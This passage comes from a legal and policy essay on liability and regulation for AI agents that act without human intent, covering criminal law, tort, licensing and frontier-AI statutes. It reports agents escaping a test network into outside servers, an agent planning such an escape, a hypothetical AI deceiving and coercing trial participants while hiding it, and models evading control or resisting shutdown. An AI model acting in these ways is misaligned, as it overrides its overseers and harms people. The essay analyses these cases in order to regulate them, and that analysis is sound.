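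This argument is persuasive when the defendant stands to lose money, as in defamation and copyright, the two applications Ayres and Balkin work through. It is much less persuasive for serious crimes. A program can't go to prison, so an engineer or executive would serve the sentence, and the requirement of a guilty mind protects that person's liberty.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Abbott and Sarch discuss cases in which no human seems to be at fault. They begin with the Random Darknet Shopper, a program that artists gave $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on an online market. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport for an exhibition in Switzerland. The police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

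People had released that program on an illegal market, so Abbott and Sarch invent a harder case. A university uses an AI system to buy class materials for new students. The system learns from students' online discussions of engineering projects, buys radioactive material and has it delivered to the students' rooms. The material kills some of them. The programmers and the university had lawful aims and took reasonable care. Abbott and Sarch call this a "Hard AI Crime", a case in which a machine has in effect committed a crime and no identifiable person is criminally to blame.

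One response is to convict the AI system itself. Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, proposed direct liability for AI as one of three models, and elsewhere compared it to the criminal liability of companies. Abbott and Sarch accept that such a theory could be coherent. A conviction might deter developers and express society's condemnation. But they reject direct liability because it would require radical changes to the law, including some form of legal personality for AI. They also object that legal persons tend to acquire more rights over time, as American companies did when they gained constitutional protection for their spending on political speech.

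Some legal scholars prefer to hold a "Responsible Person" to account. For a commercial system, this would by default be the manufacturer or supplier. For other systems, it would be the owner, or the developer if there is no owner, or the user if there is neither. A statute would require that person to supervise the system, with criminal penalties for neglecting to do so. These scholars reject a broader crime of building something that could foreseeably cause some unspecified harm, because most of the internet's early developers would have been guilty of it.

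O'Keefe and colleagues would place duties on AI agents as well. They call such an agent a "legal actor", meaning that the law can attribute actions to it and judge whether they violate its duties, even if it has no rights. They compare it to a knife that could tell it was about to be used for murder and retract its own blade. It would be reasonable to require such a knife to do so.

To establish an agent's state of mind, a court could look at its instructions, its training and the reasoning it writes as it works. If an agent wrote that a command would delete a database, that would be good evidence that it "knew". If courts found this approach unworkable, a legislature could write parallel offences for AI that require only the forbidden act, with no mental element.

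This proposal addresses the claim that no law defines what counts as wrongdoing by a system with unintended goals. O'Keefe and colleagues would borrow the definition from the law that already applies to people, so an agent would do wrong if its action would be illegal for a human. Under such a rule, the agents that entered Hugging Face would have violated a duty whatever anyone at OpenAI intended.

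But a duty affects software only if somebody makes the software comply, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect that agents won't follow the law by default. Current training methods can't guarantee that an agent will do what even a well-meaning user wants. Most of the practical burden would therefore fall on developers, who would have to design agents to obey the law.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) looks to Spanish law for an existing analogue to a legal actor without personhood, and examines whether the design is technically feasible. Feasibility is the harder question, because a duty can be written into a company's charter quickly, but nobody can yet confirm that a model has internalized one.

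The proposal was also written for agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* treats that definition as illustrative. This is sensible, because an agent needs far less ability to break into a server.

These writers disagree about whether an AI system can intend anything, but hardly any of them think it needs to be a legal person. Gervais and Nay treat an AI system's legal status, responsibility for its conduct, and how to govern it as separate questions. Rajagopalan calls personhood neither necessary nor sufficient. The lack of a guilty mind therefore explains why prosecutors can't use the hacking statute against an accidental intrusion, but not why no legislature had written a different statute.

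### Control lists need an object that can be named

Officials can put the plague bacterium or a fermenter on a control list, and an inspector can recognise either. An unintended goal isn't an object they can list and recognise in this way. A model's weights are a file of numbers whether or not the model has such a goal.

The rules on living modified organisms are an exception, because they don't have to name what they regulate. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty adopted in 2000, covers any living organism with a new combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology, without listing species or specifying what harm they might do. Before the first shipment of modified seeds for planting, for example, the importing country must receive a risk assessment and agree to the shipment. If a modified organism accidentally escapes and may cross a border, the country where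 it escaped must notify the countries likely to be affected.

The exception is a strong one because a modified plant has no purpose, can spread by itself and might do something its designers never wanted. A drafter could likewise define AI models by how developers made them, as the abandoned American control on model weights did by setting a threshold for training computation. But a plant is easier to assess, because biologists can compare a modified maize plant with its unmodified parent, which farmers have grown for generations. An AI model usually has a predecessor too, but nobody has comparable evidence that the predecessor is safe.

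### Treaties grew from weapons that states had built or used

Armies used poison gas in the First World War, and several governments had biological weapons programmes before they agreed to ban such weapons. No government has set out to build an AI system that pursues goals nobody gave it, so a disarmament treaty would have no stockpile or programme to eliminate.

States have occasionally acted earlier. In 1995 they adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army was known to have used one widely in battle. This is only a partial counterexample to the explanation, because the protocol bans a weapon that somebody would have to design for a hostile purpose.

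The Cartagena Protocol is a better counterexample because it has nothing to do with weapons. But such treaties can be slow, and this one came about 27 years after scientists first moved genes between organisms in the laboratory in the early 1970s. The United States, Canada and Argentina, which are among the largest growers of modified crops, never joined. An AI treaty without the United States and China would be even weaker, because so many of the leading developers are there.

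### Agencies form around harms already suffered

The history of American regulation strongly supports this explanation. Congress required proof of drug safety in 1938 after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people. Federal aircraft certification began in the 1920s, when crashes were putting customers off flying. The current rules on select agents followed the anthrax letters.

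Nuclear power law also followed harm, though the harm came from atomic bombs rather than power stations. In 1954 Congress required private companies to get a licence before operating a reactor, three years before the country's first full-scale nuclear power station opened. By then everyone involved knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the government already had an atomic energy agency that owned the fuel.

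Laboratory containment is a much better exception, because scientists acted on a possible danger before anyone was known to have fallen ill. In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar, California, followed in 1975, and the National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines in 1976. The guidelines matched the level of physical containment to each experiment's risk, and for some work also required weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory.

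These guidelines were binding only on institutions that took federal money. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered several bills to extend them to private laboratories but passed none, though the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted its own ordinance. The agency relaxed the rules as researchers gained experience and no disaster occurred.

Asilomar therefore shows that regulators can act before anyone is hurt in a field where researchers ask for restrictions and one public funder pays for most of the work. At least some AI researchers have asked for restrictions, but no single public funder pays for most AI work, because the largest developers spend private money and compete with one another.

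### What inspectors of aircraft and reactors can measure

A licensing body needs a standard that a machine can pass or fail. American rules say that a failure capable of destroying an airliner must be "extremely improbable", and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally takes this to mean about one such failure in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer could fly a test aircraft for that long, so engineers do arithmetic with known failure rates. If each of two independent sensors fails about once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

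10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

or one in ten billion.

This calculation works because the two failures are independent. Suppose instead that a company uses a second copy of an AI model to supervise the first, and that each makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 hours. Whatever misled the first copy may well mislead the second, so the chance of both failing in a given hour could be close to one in 100,000, which is 100,000 times as high as it would be if the failures were independent.

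Testing the whole system is not an easy substitute. If an agent completes *n* independent runs without a break-in, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true break-in rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in a million, it would need about three million runs without a break-in. At a million tasks a day, that rate could still mean about one break-in a day. The estimate also holds only if the agent behaves the same way in the test as it would elsewhere, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that misaligned systems may deceive their developers.

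Aviation regulators had a similar problem with ordinary software, which doesn't wear out at a predictable rate the way a sensor does. They responded by examining how the manufacturer wrote it. To find functions nobody asked for in the most critical systems, engineers must trace the code back to stated requirements and look for code that serves none of them. Engineers can't do this with a trained model, because it has billions of weights and no one can say which requirement any one of them serves.

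Certification doesn't catch every flaw. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false sensor readings. But governments could ground the whole fleet without showing that anyone had intended the software to do this, and investigators had flight recorders, maintenance records and a design they could analyze piece by piece.

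In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that nuclear regulation is a poor model for AI because regulators know how to make a nuclear power station safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He thinks the only rule that could ensure safety is a global ban on models above some level of ability.

Licensing could begin before there is any standard for the models themselves. In 1976 nobody knew how dangerous the new genetics was, but the guidelines still specified what laboratories had to contain. An AI regulator could similarly require isolation, records and incident reports. Some of what AI lacked is also becoming available. The disclosures of 2026 provide a first, patchy set of failure data, and outside organisations now test many models before release, but no American agency yet has the power to declare that a model has failed.

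### A goal can exist before any act

In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to be addicted to narcotics. A state may punish people for buying or possessing drugs, but not merely for being addicted. If the law can't punish a person for a condition, it might also seem unable to do much about a model that would break into a server if it had the chance.

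The rule in *Robinson* protects people, but the law routinely regulates the condition of things. Under California's dog law, officials can declare a dog potentially dangerous if it has twice in three years, unprovoked and away from home, made somebody take defensive action to avoid injury, even if it has never bitten anyone. The owner must then keep it securely fenced or on a lead. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition in one aircraft, and the condition probably exists in others of the same type, it can order repairs to all of them, even if the others have flown perfectly so far.

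This explanation therefore fails for law in general, but it is right that somebody has to detect the condition. An inspector can see a crack in a wing, and neighbours can describe how a dog behaved. O'Keefe and colleagues hope that research on the inner workings of models will eventually show whether a system foresaw a result or aimed at it, but they warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. A rule modelled on the dog law might instead count documented attempts during testing, which an official could at least check.

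### Charging for a disaster that hasn't happened

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, normally applies only after somebody is hurt. That makes it a poor deterrent to disasters so large that no company could pay for the damage or no court would be left to hear the case. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes where compensation would not be feasible.

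His solution is to charge companies for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. When honest recruitment goes badly, the system deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury also finds that using such a system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

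0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

The amount depends on the jury's estimate of 0.2 per cent. If the jury had estimated 0.002 per cent instead, each participant would get $200,000, and it is hard to imagine what evidence a jury could use to choose between the two estimates. Weil accepts that this is a formidable problem, but replies that regulators also have to estimate such risks, earlier and with less information.

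American law on punitive damages is another obstacle. These damages normally require malice or recklessness, and *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, finds no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. The punitive award in the example is 200 times the compensation, but the Supreme Court has said that few awards above a single-digit multiple will be constitutional. Congress or a state legislature could change some of these rules, but not a constitutional limit.

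Weil also wants strict liability for some AI harms, because negligence is hard to prove. The victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and current law doesn't count withholding the AI from release as one. Courts could impose strict liability under the existing rule on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. That rule applies to uncommon activities that carry a high risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful. AI agents are becoming common, and most computer break-ins hurt nobody physically, so a judge could easily decide that the rule doesn't fit. Abbott and Sarch doubt that using AI is unusually dangerous, since in some jobs it may soon be safer than relying on people.

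Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whose article Weil was answering, give tort law a smaller role, mostly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. In early 2026 Weil still wanted liability to play the central role, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). He combines it with compulsory insurance that would cost more for models with more dangerous abilities, so that a cautious insurer has a say before a model is released.

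Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if small accidents rarely precede large ones. The scheme might even make that situation more likely, because a company that pays heavily for near misses has a reason to eliminate them without doing much about the underlying danger. The intrusions of 2026 are mildly encouraging, since they were the kind of limited, traceable accidents his approach needs.

### One intrusion, three versions

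Suppose an AI agent finds a password, enters a medical laboratory's server and copies a file of test results. The laboratory spends $40,000 investigating. In the first version, a criminal ordered the agent to steal the file. In the second, a tester at an AI company set the agent a hacking exercise on a practice network and carelessly left the network connected to the internet.

In the third version, the tester isolates the network properly. The agent's working notes contain a plan to find a way out and enter the laboratory's server, but the test ends before the agent tries anything, and the laboratory never learns of the plan.

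| | Ordered by a criminal | Caused by a careless tester | Planned but not begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a person intend the break-in? | Yes | No | No |
| Is there a federal hacking offence? | Yes, by the criminal | Probably not | No |
| Can the laboratory sue? | Yes, if it can find the criminal | Perhaps, for negligence under state law | No, because it has lost nothing |
| Must the company stop using the agent? | No, unless a court or regulator orders it to | No, unless a court or regulator orders it to | No |
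| What if a human employee had done the same unprompted? | Not applicable, since the criminal gave the order | The employee would be guilty, and perhaps the company too | Probably no crime, because a plan alone is not an attempt |

The agent does the same thing in the first two versions, and the laboratory suffers the same loss. The only difference is a human's state of mind, which determines whether anyone has committed a crime.

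The criminal's agent might also do harm that nobody ordered. Abbott and Sarch discuss an extreme example in which hackers use AI to steal currency and it unexpectedly shuts down an electrical grid. They suggest a new offence modelled on felony murder, under which a burglar can be guilty of murder if a startled homeowner dies of a heart attack. The new offence would close the gap Krook found when a criminal's agent commits an extra, unforeseen crime, but many lawyers already think felony murder is unfair.

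The last row shows that the law treats the agent in the third version no more leniently than a person. An employee who writes a plan for a burglary in a notebook and goes home has probably committed no crime either. But unlike the employee's notebook, which reveals little about anyone else, the model's notes are evidence about every copy of the model. If the company sells the model to a thousand customers, they may all get the same tendency. Aircraft regulation deals with this situation by treating a defect in one machine as a warning about the whole design.

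The notes would also matter if the company read them and then ran the agent again without checking the network. A break-in the following week would resemble the second version, except that the company could no longer say it was unexpected. The plan could become the best evidence in a negligence case, even though it isn't a legal wrong in itself.

### Structure, timing or no gap at all

The evidence for a structural gap is strongest in criminal law. The hacking statute requires intent, which accidental intrusions lack, and Rajagopalan's history suggests that this is part of a much older pattern. But *Park* shows that Congress can create crimes that don't require intent, and aircraft law shows that officials can act against a machine without blaming anybody. Since a legislature can change the structure in a few paragraphs, the structure doesn't explain much about why no rule exists.

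Timing better explains why there is no agency. In 2019, Abbott and Sarch saw no need yet for strict criminal liability, partly because no high-profile Hard AI Crimes had occurred. Senators announced a bill less than three months after the Hugging Face intrusion. But some statutes that name loss of control predate the 2026 incidents, so lawmakers were not simply waiting for an accident.

Other lawyers deny there is much of a gap. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a developer shouldn't escape a negligence claim just because an agent caused an injury by a strange or obscure route. Older cases support this. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but the House of Lords held the employer liable because a burn from a lamp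 was foreseeable. After the disclosures of 2026, a developer will find it hard to argue that a break-in by a hacking agent is an unforeseeable kind of harm.

Product law is moving in the same direction. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, doesn't require proof of carelessness, and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. But only individuals can claim under it, for harms such as injury, property damage and the loss of private data, so a business couldn't use it to claim compensation if an AI agent entered its server.

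Ordinary law therefore works well when an agent injures somebody, and less well when a company loses only time and money. American courts have not yet applied it to an intrusion that nobody prompted. The law provides no remedy in the third version of the story, because there is no injury to compensate. A regulator with the FAA's powers could suspend every copy of that model because of the plan in its notes, but it would first need a way to tell a model that would carry out the plan from one that had only written it down.

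## What AI-specific rules borrow from older prohibitions

A regulator who wanted to act on the plan in a model's notes would first have to invent a standard. For help with weapons and hacking, rule-makers can start from ends that older law already bans. Companies and legislators have turned those bans into thresholds for AI models in roughly four steps:

1. Take a banned end, such as making a biological weapon.
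2. Ask how much a model would contribute to it.
3. Test the model with people who know the field, such as virologists or professional hackers.
4. Attach a duty to the result, for example to add safeguards before releasing the model.

The second step replaces the purpose test in the weapons statutes, which distinguishes a poisoner from a vaccine maker. That test doesn't work for AI models, because the developer's purpose is nearly always lawful and nobody knows the purposes of the model's future users. Rule-makers therefore have to use the size of the contribution to decide which models are dangerous.

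### Company thresholds

Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic wrote in the June 2026 system card (safety document) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not reached CB-2.

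Both statements can be true, since a model might save an expert team months of work on a known weapon without helping it invent a worse one. But the judgement depends on what counts as "significant", and the company making that judgement also sells the model. Anthropic also sets its own duties. In May 2025 it gave Claude Opus 4 filters against weapons questions and tighter security for its weights, because it could not rule out that the model had reached an earlier version of the lower level.

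OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) defines a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at this level. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later but limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

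The Critical level doesn't depend on intent or authorisation, the two main tests in hacking law. A model that can break into a power company's network is at that level whether a spy directs it, a security firm uses it with permission, or it acts unprompted. The threshold is therefore useful for unintended break-ins too, but it doesn't separate attackers from defenders, a problem OpenAI handled by deciding who gets access.

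### A trial with 153 novices

An AI model's contribution to a prohibited act can be hard to measure even when the prohibition is clear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Some could use AI models and the others had only the internet. Over the summer of 2025, they attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic material.

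In the AI group, four of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed the main workflow, compared with five of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate that runs from about a fifth of the internet group's rate to nearly three times it, so the result is compatible with AI being a serious hindrance or a serious help.

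A larger trial would narrow the range, but this one would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the 6.6 per cent success rate.

The results for individual tasks were more suggestive. The AI group did better on four of the five, and 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. No laboratory result can settle whether a factor of 1.4 would count as "significant" help.

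The models in the trial were more than a year old by September 2026, and the participants were novices, so the result is weak evidence of how much a newer model would help a trained team. No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with a 2026 model. Companies therefore rely heavily on expert judgement and written tests, which are faster but don't show whether anyone could do the work in a laboratory.

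### Three clauses in the new laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) made this approach American policy. It required companies to report their most powerful models and safety test results to the government. It defined the models of concern by three examples of dangerous abilities: help with weapons, hacking, and evasion of human control. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

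California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, has the same three parts. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three listed things.

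Under SB 53's text, a model that evades its developer's control but could never do harm on the scale the law specifies poses no catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* instead presents the casualty figure and the three acts as four alternatives, which would make the law much broader.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amended act uses the same definition as California's law. Illinois adopted Senate Bill 315 in July 2026 with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls virtually identical.

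The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to manage "systemic risks", and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. The relevant part of the code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, does not define these risks by a minimum number of deaths.

| Text | Weapons | Hacking | Loss of control |
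|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Enabling powerful attacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws | Permitting evasion of human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation" |
| California, New York and Illinois | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing such a weapon | A cyberattack by the model with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
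| EU code of practice | Enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons, including by lowering barriers or increasing the impact | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by lowering barriers | Humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |

The AI-specific rules on weapons borrow the most from existing law. Older law already prohibits weapons such as nerve gas, so these rules don't have to justify the prohibition and can focus on how much a model helps. The state laws also exclude information available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion works like the one for published information in export law and serves as a rough test of uplift.

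The executive order and the EU code both cover models that help people hack, but the state laws cover hacking only when the model does it by itself. Their clause on assistance is limited to weapons. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. A developer could argue that the criminals' own supervision counted as meaningful human supervision, so the risk of a similar but much larger attack would not be a "catastrophic risk" under the California statute.

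### Conduct that would be a crime if a human did it

Besides cyberattacks, the second Californian clause covers unsupervised conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This solves several of the problems that stop prosecutors from using ordinary criminal law against an accidental intrusion, because nobody has to treat the model as a legal person or find a human who wanted the result. The legislature also didn't have to write a new code of conduct for machines, since it could refer to crimes it had defined long ago.

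The clause applies whether a criminal launched the agent and walked away or the agent acted on an unintended goal. It resembles O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal that an agent should count as doing wrong when its action would be illegal for a person, but California uses the comparison only to classify risks.

The listed crimes are hard to apply to AI agents because they depend on the offender's mental state. Suppose an agent running a drug company's production line skips a sterility check to meet a deadline it was given, and 60 patients die. In California, a human manager who skipped the check while aware that this endangered patients' lives might be guilty of murder, on the principle applied to Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed a neighbor. A manager who never thought about the danger would be guilty of involuntary manslaughter at most, and manslaughter is not on the list.

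Whoever classifies the agent's conduct must therefore decide what state of mind to give the imaginary human. They could check the agent's written reasoning for signs that it had taken the danger into account, or infer a state of mind from what it did. The statute doesn't specify which method to use. If the agent's conduct counts as manslaughter, the company might not have to report the 60 deaths unless they also resulted from a "loss of control".

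California's list also omits vandalism. An agent with legitimate access to a dam's controls might open the gates and destroy a billion dollars' worth of empty warehouses. If a human did this, the natural charge would be vandalism. It is not theft or extortion, and it is hard to call it a cyberattack when the operator gave the agent the password.

House Bill 3506 in the Illinois General Assembly borrowed more broadly, referring to any crime in the state's criminal code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and to soliciting or aiding such a crime. That would cover the careless drug company agent and probably the dam. Illinois enacted the Californian list instead. A short list is easier for a company to apply when assessing risks in advance, but it leaves out crimes that an AI agent may be more likely to commit than murder.

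### What counts as evading control

Legislators couldn't use the same technique for the third clause, because hardly any human crime resembles evading a developer's control. An employee who ignores her manager or walks out has usually committed no crime. The closest offence is escape from custody, which applies only to someone whom a court or police officer has lawfully detained. So the state laws use a new, undefined phrase, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

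The word "or" leaves it unclear whose control matters, the developer's or the user's. If a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, the model has arguably evaded the developer's control, but it has fully obeyed the user, and this is ordinary misuse. A model that refuses a dangerous order because its developer trained it to has, in a sense, escaped the user's control, though that is good design. The requirement of catastrophic harm will exclude most harmless refusals, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

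"Evading" also suggests that the model is working to avoid control. The word would cover a model that copies its own weights to a stranger's server, but not one that keeps running because an engineer wired the off switch badly. However, the Californian legislature's findings describe the dangers as arising from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and list loss of control among the examples. The statute also sets no minimum duration for an evasion, so a court could read it to cover both a ten-minute incident and a permanent loss of control, which Stix and colleagues would distinguish.

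The EU code has a better definition because it concerns what people can still do. An evaluator can give a model a new instruction, try to retrain it, try to switch it off, and record whether each attempt works. "Reliably" still needs a number, but it is clear what the evaluator would count. The code also lists possible causes, including misalignment with human intent, deception and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

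The code also lists "lawlessness", which closely resembles the Californian comparison with human crimes. It means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that similar people would have, or to other people's legally protected interests. "Reasonable regard" is an objective standard, like negligence, so applying it does not require imagining a human's state of mind. Lawlessness also covers duties outside criminal law. The code treats it as a possible source of risk for the developer to assess, but does not make lawless acts an offence.

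California separately defines a "critical safety incident" that developers must report, and the Hugging Face intrusion shows how narrow the definition is. It covers four things:

- Theft, alteration or unauthorised access involving the model's weights, if it causes death or injury. Nobody has reported either at Hugging Face.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk. The losses were nowhere near $1 billion.
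- "Loss of control" that causes death or injury. Even if the agents were out of control, they hurt nobody.
- A model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The fourth is the only one that might fit. OpenAI designed the exercise to elicit hacking, not deception of its own staff, so the exception for evaluations may not apply. But escaping from an isolated network isn't necessarily deceptive, and OpenAI could also dispute that the escape showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. So the law may not have required a report of the best-known case of AI agents leaving their test environment, even though it names loss of control.

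### Duties and penalties

The three states place the heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must cover models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

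| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Main duties besides the framework | Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same as California, and file a disclosure statement before developing or running a model | The same as New York, and pay for an independent audit every year | Proceed only if the developer has determined that the risks are acceptable |
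| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

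All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue test, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement, much as a laboratory needs a registration for the plague bacterium. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the state's new AI office can ask for more. However, the act doesn't make approval depend on whether the model is safe, whereas the CDC can inspect a laboratory before deciding on its application.

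Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois's annual audit has no equivalent in California or New York. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate sent to the House bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls.

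The EU code goes furthest. A developer that finds a risk unacceptable must take steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, then reassess the risk. Signatories also commit to treating the model as a possible insider threat and protecting its weights against theft or sabotage by the model. The code is voluntary, so fines are for breaching the AI Act, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

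### Proposals in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would build on the state laws. It keeps the three clauses but closes two of their gaps. It adds cyber weapons to the clause on assistance, so it would cover a model that helps human hackers. It also makes any "loss of control" of a frontier model a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face incident would probably qualify, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control" either.

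The bill replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance that is "not publicly available". The new standard would be easier to check, because an evaluator can search the literature. But it may cover a trivial unpublished tip and miss an excellent explanation of textbook material, even though the explanation could help a novice more.

The largest change is a power to stop a model. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how it would work:

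1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. A provisional order can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days.
3. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
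4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington.

A violation could cost $10 million a day, or $450 million over the full term of a provisional order, and a wilful violation would be a crime. An order does not require a victim, and it can apply to a model that has never left the company's data centre. This makes it more like an order grounding an aircraft than like anything in the state laws.

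The bill loosely defines the risk that triggers an order. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of great harm. A risk can be present today even if the harm is years away, so read literally, the bill would allow an order against almost any model that poses a catastrophic risk. A court would probably require the harm to be close in time, but the bill should include that requirement.

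The power would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have prevented the suspension of Claude Fable 5, because Commerce relied on a different ground.

Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, which leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

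Requiring the government to go to a judge first gives a company more protection against a hasty or political order. It could also delay action in an emergency, although courts can issue temporary orders within hours. Anthropic has an interest in the question because Commerce sent it a letter that made it switch off two models. Baker Botts notes that AI has not yet caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, judging by the incident reports that leading laboratories have disclosed.

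Senator Maria Cantwell's framework has no such threshold, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes it. The framework would require developers to promptly report material incidents, including loss of control over autonomous agents, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. These requirements would apply to Case C more directly than existing state laws do, but the framework is a policy outline and would only require a report.

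Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal safety agency. Crowell & Moring list three of the abilities in the bill's definition of superintelligence: speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorisation, and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down.

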